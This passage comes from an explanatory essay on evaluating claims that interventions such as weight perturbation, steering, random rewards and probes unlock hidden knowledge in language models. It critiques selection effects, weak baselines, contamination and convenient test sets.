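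Dufour and colleagues found a drop of this kind. They altered copies of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and tested them on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The best copy beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it but by only 2.4 points on new ones.

### Neural Thickets

Gan and Isola made up to 5,000 copies of a model, adding random noise to all the weights of each, and selected the 50 that scored best on 200 examples of a task. Those 50 then voted on each new question. On Countdown, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6%. The winner's curse does not explain the final scores, because the copies were tested on different questions from those used to select them.

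They explain such gains by proposing that a large trained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, each better than the original at some tasks and worse at others. They think specialists are so common that randomly changing the weights often produces one. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, making 500 altered copies of each. As the models grew, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K's school mathematics questions and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

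If every copy were exactly as good as the original, about half would match or beat it by chance, which makes these shares less striking. Copies that led by wider margins also became more common as the models grew, but some of those probably led by luck.

To measure specialisation, Gan and Isola ranked the copies on each of seven tasks and calculated

discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings on different tasks

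Discordance is 0 if the same copies do best on every task, and near 1 if doing well on one task doesn't predict doing well on the others. It rose with model size, which the paper takes as evidence of specialists. But equally good copies whose scores differ only by luck would also have a discordance near 1. If the noise mostly damaged small models, it would lower their scores on all tasks together and keep their discordance low. Scoring the copies again on new questions from the same tasks would show whether the supposed specialists kept their rankings.

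### The same gains without altered weights

Dufour and colleagues reproduced large gains with Gan and Isola's published code, then tried to get the same gains without changing any weights. They added a random number to the model's score for each token in its vocabulary. Each variant kept the same set of random numbers for every step and every question, so it always slightly favoured some tokens over others. They then selected and voted as before. They also ran a plain vote among 50 ordinary samples, with no selection. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 5,000 variants of each kind, the results were:

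| Task | Greedy answer | Plain vote | Altered weights | Altered token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 67.3% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| OlympiadBench, competition mathematics | 27.0% | 38.2% | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| MBPP, short programs | 62.8% | 73.6% | 73.2% | 72.6% |
| ROCStories, ordering sentences | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
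| USPTO, classifying chemical reactions | 28.6% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 39.8% |

Across four models and seven tasks, altering weights and altering token scores did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 comparisons. Altering token scores did significantly better in three of the others and worse in three. The gains therefore do not require specialists among the altered weights.

On Countdown, the plain vote gained 25 points without altering anything or using the answer key. This is good evidence that OLMo can solve many more of these puzzles than it does with greedy decoding. The random noise contributed little to the improvement.

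The comparison on MATH-500 depends on the settings. When Dufour and colleagues allowed longer outputs, the plain vote scored 77.7%. Selecting from 1,000 copies with altered weights scored 74.7%, and selecting from 5,000 scored 80.7%.

Gan and Isola had reported a much lower score for plain voting, only 66.8% on Countdown for the same OLMo model. Because voting did poorly, they argued that their method was not just recovering answers that the models knew but only sometimes gave. Some of their baseline figures are hard to reconcile. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, they list 30.8% for the majority vote but 19.5% for a row that a footnote defines as pass@50. A vote cannot return a right answer that none of the attempts contains, so these two figures cannot come from the same 50 samples. The higher voting scores from Dufour and colleagues make Gan and Isola's argument much weaker, at least for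 OLMo.

Selection matters more for weak models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 12.5% with greedy answers and 24.9% with a plain vote. It scored 33.2% with selected copies that had altered weights, and 40.4% with selected variants that had altered token scores. Voting alone rarely finds the right answer if that answer is rarely the most common one, so removing the worst variants helps.

### A gain on new questions without any chemistry

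In the USPTO task, the model sorts chemical reactions into ten types, one of which makes up 31.9% of the test. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 6.3% with greedy decoding. With either kind of altered variant, its score rose to exactly 31.9%, the score it would get by always naming the most common type. The 3-billion-parameter version rose from 7.0%, also to 31.9%.

One round of selection produced these gains of about 25 points on held-out questions by favouring variants that gave the most common answer, so the gains are not evidence of any knowledge of chemistry.

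OLMo's 42.6% is well above 31.9%, so it distinguishes some reactions. But its accuracy is misleading too. In a separate comparison with 1,000 variants of each kind, altering token scores gave higher accuracy than altering weights (42.7% against 39.4%) but lower balanced accuracy (26.7% against 29.7%). Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each type of reaction, so every type counts equally. Always naming one type would score 10% on this measure.

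### What the reanalysis leaves open

Dufour and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out useful structure near a model's weights. Their language experiments used models with up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola saw the highest densities in larger models. Equal scores also do not prove that two methods work the same way.

Some of their other results are evidence about how the method works. When a small change to OLMo's weights changed its most probable next token, a simple linear estimate of the effect on the token scores predicted the same new token 89.7% of the time. On nine of twelve pairs of model and task, combining altered weights with altered token scores did no better than the stronger method alone. On 200 new Countdown questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. If the selected copies were specialists, they should have beaten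 the random ones by more than 0.3 points, and most of the jump to over 90% must have come from voting.

Gröger and colleagues also retested selected copies. They made 300 randomly altered copies of each of 18 models, kept the 20 that scored best on GSM8K, and tested those on new questions. On average, only a fifth of the selected copies still beat the original, and for six models none did. They still think random search sometimes finds real improvements. In tests of nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, they first measured how much they could change a successful intervention before it stopped working. Random search found an improved copy in 17% of cases in the quarter that allowed the most change, and in no cases in the quarter that allowed the least.

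### One shift for every question

In their main experiment, Gröger and colleagues added the same numbers to each layer for every input. They learned these numbers from labelled examples instead of finding them by random search. On new questions, this method matched LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of extra weights.

The log₂ N limit is too high here to rule out that the shift stores the answers. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift contains 43,008 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold about 690,000 bits, far more than the answers to a few hundred questions would take up. The test on new questions is therefore essential. Every question gets the same shift, so any difference between the answers to two new questions has to come from the original model's own computation.

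They also trained shifts for OLMo-2-7B at 15 stages of its training, and the results further support the idea that a shift relies on something the model has already learned. After the model had read 9 billion tokens, a shift raised its accuracy at classifying texts from 57% to 86%. On school science questions, however, a shift did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until the model had read 105 billion tokens. In another test at 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in 40 or more of 42 scripts, such as Thai, while a shift managed only 7 or 8. The two did about equally well by 105 billion tokens, so LoRA could apparently teach the model something at the earlier stage that a constant shift could not.

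But success on new questions doesn't always show that a model already had the information. The arbitrary lookup table that a shift could store assigned a word to each letter of the alphabet. The model had to reply with the word for the input's first letter. The shift did as well as LoRA on new inputs, but every first letter had appeared in training, so the model didn't need any new table entries. A stricter test would leave some letters out of training. For ordinary knowledge, the held-out questions should depend on facts that the training examples neither state nor imply.

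Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Gröger and colleagues report that the changes LoRA makes for individual inputs have an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with their mean, where 1 means the same direction. They use this to show that LoRA pushes all inputs in nearly the same direction, but a LoRA with random weights scores 0.84. The mean direction of the trained LoRA is better evidence, because its similarity with the separately trained shift is 0.64, compared with 0.06 for the random one. Keeping only the part of LoRA's change that all inputs share preserved 85% of its gain, while removing that part preserved between 61% and 84%, depending on how they removed it. The shared part is therefore enough for most of the gain, but often isn't necessary for it.

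A constant shift could also raise scores by correcting how often the model gives each answer. Dufour and colleagues found this in an image model telling land birds from water birds against misleading backgrounds. Random changes to the scores for the two classes raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 5.0 points, and a simple correction to the cut-off between the classes did equally well. Many of the 17 tasks used by Gröger and colleagues also involve multiple choice or classification. Their results are good evidence of navigation and of abilities the models had before the shift, but they don't separate gains in knowledge of the subject from gains in format or in the balance between answers.

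### Methods that never consult the key

Power sampling uses only the model's own probabilities. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power greater than 1, rescales the results to add up to 1, and samples from them. This favours complete answers that already had a high probability.

A low temperature does the same to each token separately, which can lead to a different answer. Take a case like the earlier one in which greedy decoding missed the most probable answer. Token A has a probability of 0.6 and four equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.15. Token B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to the same answer nine times out of ten, which gives that answer a probability of 0.36. The probability of the main B answer depends on the method:

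| Method | Probability of the main B answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 36% |
| Temperature of 1/4 | 16% |
| Power sampling with a power of 4 | 89% |

Calculating this exactly would require a list of every possible answer. A program can approximate it by repeatedly having the model rewrite part of its answer and using the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. If power sampling beats greedy decoding, the model's probabilities for whole answers contained information that the greedy answer did not show. But the most probable answer may still be wrong, and a researcher who tries several powers and reports the one that scores best has used the answer key to choose the power.

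*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes an even simpler intervention. A model turns each token of its input into a vector. The experimenters added several random vectors to the input, with their average and spread matched to those of real token vectors, and drew new ones for each attempt. The random vectors could not contain an answer, and nobody selected them for their results.

The largest gains came from base models that received their questions in a chat format they had not been trained on:

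| Qwen2.5-Math model and test | No random vectors | Random vectors before the input | Random vectors after the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 34.4% | 61.6% | 48.8% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 37.5% | 66.1% | 50.2% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 52.2% | 57.4% | 69.4% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 58.3% | 56.3% | 75.9% |

These are averages over five sets of random draws that varied little, so one lucky draw does not explain them. The models could evidently solve many more problems than they did in the unfamiliar format. But the random vectors probably helped by disrupting the format's effect, and a suitable format might have worked as well or better. Models trained for chat gained little, and one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell from 85.8% to 76.3% on GSM8K when the vectors were placed before the input.

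The better position also differed between the two models. A researcher who tried both positions and reported only the better one would be using the correct answers to select the result, even though the vectors are random.

*From Noise to Diversity* explains the effect through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier positions when it computes the next token. If there are L random vectors and n real tokens, the share of attention that goes to the random ones is

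L / (L + n·e^g)

Here g measures how much more strongly the real tokens attract attention. If g is 0, ten random vectors receive 9% of the attention when there are 100 real tokens, but 1% when there are 1,000. The disturbance is therefore strongest at the start, where it can change the direction of the answer, and weakens as the model writes. Measurements on one model showed this decline.

Random vectors are also a check on methods that train the vectors they insert. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 95.5% with no added vectors, 95.6% with random ones, and between 94.7% and 95.1% with three methods that optimise the vectors. If a trained method improved some other model, an experimenter who hadn't tested random vectors might credit the training, even if inserting almost anything would have helped.

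### Freezing the method and matching the comparison

Before looking at the held-out questions, a researcher has to freeze everything that could affect the score, including the prompt, the layer and strength of the intervention, the number of attempts, and the rule for choosing a final answer. Gröger and colleagues did this when they compared their shift with other forms of steering. They chose each method's strength on 200 instructions and reported results on 800 others. The choice of strength mattered because their trained shifts typically kept at least 90% of their effect only between 0.80 and 1.34 times their original strength.

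The researcher with 400 questions would also have to change her design, because she made new random copies for each question and so cannot choose a copy on some questions and test it on others. She could instead make 50 copies once, choose the one that gets the most right on 200 questions, and test it on the other 200. If every copy has a 1% chance of guessing each answer, the best will typically get five or six right on the first set and about two on the second. If it gets 30 right on the second set, guessing at that rate cannot explain the result.

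She would still need to show that her particular intervention mattered. If she steers the model with a chosen vector, the natural comparison is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer. If she picked her vector as the best of 1,000 candidates on 200 questions, she should pick the random vector the same way, as the best of 1,000 on those questions, then test both on the held-out set. Suppose accuracy on that set is 40% without steering, 52% with her vector and 49% with the best random one. Then at most 3 of the 12 points gained are due to what distinguishes her candidates from random vectors.

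If her method takes a vote among 50 altered copies, the unchanged model should also get a vote among 50 samples. The same 200 selection questions should be used to choose its temperature or prompt. This is a fairer match than using them to choose its best seed, which would not help it on new questions. If the unchanged model then does as well as her method, it may still know the answers, but the intervention was not needed to show that.

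Held-out questions give an unbiased score only if nobody uses them to choose a method. If a researcher tests ten equally good methods on the same 200 held-out questions and reports the best score, that score will be about 5 points too high, just as if she had never set the questions aside.

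## Can the choice of questions and baseline create the effect?

A researcher can fix her method in advance, apply it without the answer key, and still measure a gain that isn't real. This happens if she tests only questions the model has just failed, or measures its original performance badly.

### Why failed questions recover on their own

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 300 questions correctly. If a researcher asks each question once, the model will get about 90 wrong. If she labels those 90 as unknown and asks them again, it will get about 63 of them right. The first answers were wrong by chance, and the probability of a correct answer is still 70%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Items chosen for an extreme result tend to be nearer the average when someone measures them again.

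The model will also get about 63 of the other 210 questions wrong on a second attempt, so it still answers about 210 correctly in total. A researcher who retests only the failures will count the 63 gains but not the losses that offset them.

If p is the chance of success on each question, the share of failures that turn into successes on the next attempt is about

average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

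This is above zero unless every p is either 0 or 1, so choosing questions by a single failure practically guarantees some unlocked answers. Consider a pool of 1,000 questions. The model has a 95% chance on 400 of them, 70% on 300, 20% on 100 and no chance on the other 200. The table shows what unaided resampling would achieve:

| Failures needed to put a question on the list | Questions on the list | Right on the next attempt | Right at least once in 50 more attempts |
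|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 98 (25%) | 190 (49%) |
| 3 in a row | 259 | 16 (6%) | 59 (23%) |
| 10 in a row | 211 | 2 (1%) | 11 (5%) |

The list in the first row is about as long as the list of the researcher with 400 questions. If her list came from a similar pool, she could have unlocked nearly half of it without changing the model, even with a perfect grader and no lucky guesses.

Requiring more failures helps, but ten failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Fifty in a row lower that limit to about 6%.

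Using the greedy answer for the first test doesn't solve the problem. Almost any intervention changes the wording of the output, so even a meaningless one will often appear to unlock an answer that the model gives in most samples but not in its greedy output, like Canberra in the earlier example.

The same problem can affect studies of what training does. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) treats questions a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards as "leaked", meaning the model had memorised them. Unless several samples confirm the first failure, that group will also contain questions the model could already answer most of the time.

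A researcher studying failures can use one batch of samples to choose the questions and a new batch to measure the model's starting accuracy on them. In the example with 300 questions, the model's accuracy on the 90 "unknown" ones would be 70% in the second batch. The researcher could also keep all 300 questions and subtract the number that changed from right to wrong from the number that changed from wrong to right. With no real effect, this net gain would have a standard deviation of about 11 questions, so it would have to exceed about 22 to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

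### How a bad first test creates a gain

A baseline is weak if it gives the unchanged model less chance to succeed than it would have in sensible use. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of problems, but 30% of its solutions exceed the output token limit. If length is unrelated to correctness, the model will score 49%. Training that only shortens its solutions, so that 95% of them fit, would raise the score to 66.5% without enabling the model to solve anything new.

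In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that short token limits lowered scores on mathematics tests. Models trained for chat also did worse without the chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, though some base models may do better without one. Strict answer extraction can also lower the baseline score.

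The same model can have very different starting scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The experiments in *From Noise to Diversity* started from 52.2%, using a chat format the model had not been trained on. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that meaningless placeholder text raised the same model's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, more than any established prompt tested. A researcher who compared an elaborate new prompt only with the default could easily credit a similar gain to the new prompt's content.

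The software around a model can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for one model in two harnesses, which are programs that pass the model its task and carry out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations:

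| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart. At low effort, changing only the harness changes the score by 80.5 points. Each score is valid for its purpose. The Standard harness is for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other shows what Astra can do with features its developer designed for it. The difference is poor evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has more information to work with at each step.

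People can easily compare scores from different harnesses by accident. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

### How much a score moves by itself

Even with the right prompt and harness, a single run can mislead. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and on other mathematics benchmarks. They varied one condition at a time and report differences as large as these:

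| What changed | Largest differences reported |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens from sampling | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

They then retested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs each on AIME. Three of these, the Open-RS models, were made by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. Their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. When retested on AIME 2024, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original model. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same original model, reached 37.0% and also improved on the other benchmarks.

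The starting model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If someone ran the model twice with no training in between, the second score would be at least 10 points higher than the first about one time in 14. With ten runs before training and ten after, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the averages would be about 4 points.

However, more runs cannot make up for having few questions. They give a more precise score for the same 30 questions, but little information about whether a gain would appear on 30 other questions.

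### Gains from random rewards

Baselines became central to the debate about reinforcement learning in June 2025, when Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model improved even when its rewards did not favor correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the method described earlier, but changed what earned a point. In one version, each solution had a 50% chance of earning a point, whatever it contained. In another, a solution earned a point only if it gave a particular wrong answer, chosen from those the model often gave.

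In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that most had underreported the original model's performance. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the higher baseline score. They compared the papers' figures with those in Qwen's official releases and in a study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu also co-wrote, but did not rerun the models.

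The last column below shows what happens to the gains on MATH-500 if the 49.4% starting score that Shao and colleagues used is replaced by 64.3%:

| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Difference from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| The right answer to a single training question | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
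| A chosen wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Chance | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column subtracts scores from different set-ups, so it is not a corrected result. The conditions that raised the original model to 64.3% might raise the trained models too. If they added 15 points to every model's score, the original gains would be unchanged.

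Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three other models trained from it. The trained models scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, which is 12 to 15 points above the original. Their scores are close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues got with correct rewards, although the two groups' starting scores differ by 15 points. The test set-up therefore seems to affect scores much more before training than after it, and perhaps half of the 29.1-point gain came from a poor set-up in the first test. This is a rough estimate, because the two groups tested different trained models. Measuring how much random rewards add would require testing the original and the trained model in the same good set-up.

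### What random rewards might change

Shao and colleagues found that training strengthened a habit the model already had of writing computer code in its solutions. Before training, about 65% of its solutions contained code, although it couldn't run it. It was right in 60.9% of solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with any of the false rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Without any training, adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised accuracy by 15.0 points.

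More frequent use of code cannot explain the whole gain. If each kind of solution kept its original accuracy, a model that always used code would score 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Training with random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, so solutions must also have become more accurate or easier to grade.

A random reward contains no information about which solutions are good, but it can still strengthen a model's habits. In a revision of February 2026, Shao and colleagues traced this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a common setting, a reward stops pushing the probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and a penalty stops pushing it down at 0.8 times. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, which would be 1.08, but the lower limit still keeps it from falling far below 0.72. A token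 with a probability of 0.01 faces both limits, at 0.012 and 0.008. Random rewards would otherwise push up and down equally on average, so the limits tend to favour whatever the model was already likely to do.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting, a repeated choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO favoured whichever option was more likely at the start, while a standard older method didn't. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how spread out a model's choices are, because it can't learn anything from the rewards.

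This mechanism strengthens a model's common habits, whether good or bad. It could raise the score of a model whose usual approach is better than its occasional ones, but might not improve another model's score.

### Memorised questions and model families

Shao and colleagues tested eight further models, and the results depended strongly on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most rewards, including rewards for wrong answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with false rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Even within the Qwen family, the smaller mathematics model gained slowly from random rewards and improved by only 4.9 points on AMC competition problems.

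*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests another explanation for the Qwen results, which is that the training data contained test questions or their answers. This is called contamination. One sign of it is that a model can complete a test question when given only part of it. Given the first 40% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different ending and got the answer wrong.

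Training could make memorised answers easier to recall. Any resulting improvement would be evidence of hidden knowledge of a kind, but not of skill, as with the software repairs that GPT-5.2 apparently recalled.

Fresh questions help to tell recall from skill. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards for correct answers did clearly better than the others, which changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. One question is worth 3.3 points in a single run, so the gains from false rewards on the newer test are weak evidence of any effect.

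Contamination could also inflate gains from correct rewards. The retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues includes both years:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| The same model after LIMR training | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| The same model after Oat-Zero training | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| The same model after Open Reasoner Zero training | 19.7% | 15.7% |

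LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on the older test, AIME 2024, and essentially nothing on the newer one. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. The models could have memorised questions, or developers could have chosen training settings that did well on AIME 2024, but we can't tell which from these scores. Open Reasoner Zero gained on both tests, so reinforcement learning can improve performance on new questions too.

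The contamination explanation is still disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training data is not contaminated because none of its datasets appears among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But that argument concerns the questions used for reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that the model had never seen the test questions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, connect the conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task, which may or may not involve familiarity with the questions.

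Clipping and contamination can both contribute to the 21.4-point gain. Clipping explains how training can strengthen a habit without useful rewards, and contamination may explain why strengthening Qwen's habits helps so much on old tests. Nobody has established how much of the gain comes from each, or from the low starting score. Shao and colleagues first suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning learned earlier, but their revision warns that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

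### Questions that are too convenient

Even fresh questions can make a method look better than it is if they lack the difficulties of the method's intended task. This particularly affects research on getting true answers from a model when people can't check them. One approach, unsupervised elicitation, uses no human labels. Another, easy-to-hard generalisation, trains the model on easy questions that people can label, in the hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones.

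Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets are convenient in three ways: truth is the most prominent difference between the statements, true and false statements are about equally common, and every statement has a definite answer. They built datasets without these features and tested methods on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights.

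Some of the methods compared the model's scores for "true" and "false" after a statement. A bootstrapped version first added examples to the prompt, labelled with the model's own earlier judgements. Other methods used probes. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trained a probe to give confident, opposite scores to two versions of a statement, one followed by "yes" and the other by "no". A second probe used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the model's internal states for these versions differed most. An easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled comparisons of numbers. Other methods combined several probes, or mixed CCS with easy labelled examples.

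In one test, the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers had expected the professor's preference to be the most prominent of these features to the model.

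One test used LIAR, a collection of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of PCA probes followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. When the prompt asked about political leaning instead, all of them followed it, as intended. A researcher who tested only the second prompt would have concluded that the methods followed instructions well.

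### Rare cases and questions without answers

Unbalanced data caused problems too. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would give 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with the larger model. No other method exceeded 0.75. With the smaller model, the probe reached only 0.67.

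Before training its probe, CCS subtracts the average internal state for "yes" from every "yes" version, and does the same for "no", to remove the effect of the word itself. But if every training statement is true, "yes" is always right and "no" is always wrong, so the subtraction can also remove the information about truth. Consistent with this explanation, CCS did significantly worse on mathematics when all the training solutions were right. But when all of them were wrong, it did about as well as on balanced data, or better, which the explanation does not predict.

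A method that ignores the question can also score well on unbalanced test data, as the USPTO chemistry results showed. The ranking measure avoids this problem because it compares one safe sequence with one malicious sequence at a time.

The third test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle and the mathematics solutions scores near the extremes. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

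relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all scores in an equal mixture

Relative confidence is 50% if both kinds of statement have the same distribution of scores, and close to 100% if the scores for opinions cluster tightly around the average score for mathematics. Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence above 60%. The bootstrapped method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

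Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments did not include methods that retrain the whole model, and that some of the datasets are artificial. The tests also favored probes trained without labels, because the researchers used the answer key to decide which end of the scale meant "true". Someone without a key might get that backwards.

### What weak labels and easy questions teach

Weak labels are training labels that are often wrong. Their effect depends on the kind of mistakes they contain. Suppose people label statements as true or false and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are random, a probe that tracks the truth will agree with 80% of the labels, and no rule that applies to new statements can do better. But if the labellers repeat what a professor says, a probe that tracks the professor's opinion will agree with every label, while one that tracks the truth will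 still agree with only 80%. Training will then favour the professor's opinion. If the researcher tests the resulting probe on similar labels, it will score 100%, and she won't notice the problem.

A method that uses a model's own answers as labels has the same weakness, and voting among those answers does not remove mistakes the model usually makes.

Easy training questions have accurate labels, but several rules may fit them. A probe trained on comparisons such as "61 is larger than 54" could learn to detect true statements, or statements that most people would accept. Both rules give the easy examples the same labels but differ wherever most people are wrong, so good results on easy questions can't show which rule the probe learned. To find out, researchers need test questions on which the truth conflicts with popular opinion, expert endorsement or whatever else the probe might have picked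 up. They also need a reliable way to establish the correct answers, even if people facing the real task would not have one.

### Fixing the questions and the baseline first

The researcher with 400 questions could avoid much of this trouble by drawing them at random from a larger pool before she tests the model, and keeping them all, even those it answers correctly. She should use a separate set of questions to find a prompt, chat format and token limit that work well for the unchanged model, and put as much effort into this as into her intervention. She should then measure the unchanged model's accuracy on the 400 questions by sampling many answers to each, and use the same software and grader before and after the intervention.

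Her interval should reflect the number of questions as well as the number of samples. Suppose she takes 20 samples in each condition for each of 400 questions, and average accuracy rises from 40% to 46%. If the change on individual questions has a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√400 = 1.5 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 9 points. Treating all 8,000 outputs in each condition as independent would give an interval of about 4.5 to 7.5 points, which is too narrow. With only 30 questions, the interval would run from about −5 to 17 points, so the same gain would be compatible with no effect.

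She should repeat the test on models from different families. Two Qwen models may share training data and habits, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between Qwen and OLMo. OLMo's training data is also public, so she can search it for the test questions. She should also include some questions written after the training cutoff of every model she tests. If the gain appears only on old questions, or only in one family, she should limit her claim to those cases.

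## When does a reading of a model's internal states show that the model knows?

On 160 of her 400 questions, the researcher's model gave no answer that her grader accepted. To find out whether it has the information anyway, she would have to look inside the model, usually with a probe.

### What a probe learns

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the hidden state. To train a probe for correctness, a researcher gives the model many questions, each followed by a proposed answer, and records the hidden state at the end of the answer. She uses the answer key to label each example right or wrong. The most common probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

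P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. The researcher then freezes them and applies the probe to new questions.

The main doubt about this method is that the probe may learn the task from its labels, which come from outside the model, and use the hidden states only as a detailed description of the text. Llama-3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, so a probe has enough weights to fit almost any labels on 4,000 examples, even random ones. Testing on new questions rules out simple memorization of the labels, but the probe may still have learned which names are often right or what a well-formed answer looks like.

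In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe for grammar, such as one that detects nouns, is just memorising words. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 94% on the real task and 60% on the control is better evidence about the hidden states than one that scores 95% and 90%, because the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising.

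Training without labels avoids this problem, but in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued that unsupervised methods such as CCS find whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be truth. They proved that many other features satisfy the CCS training objective equally well. In one experiment they added one of two irrelevant words to each text at random, and the resulting probes often sorted the texts by that word. The tests by Canavan and colleagues also support this argument, since most methods lost accuracy when a professor favoured one of the solutions.

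### Comparing a probe with an outsider

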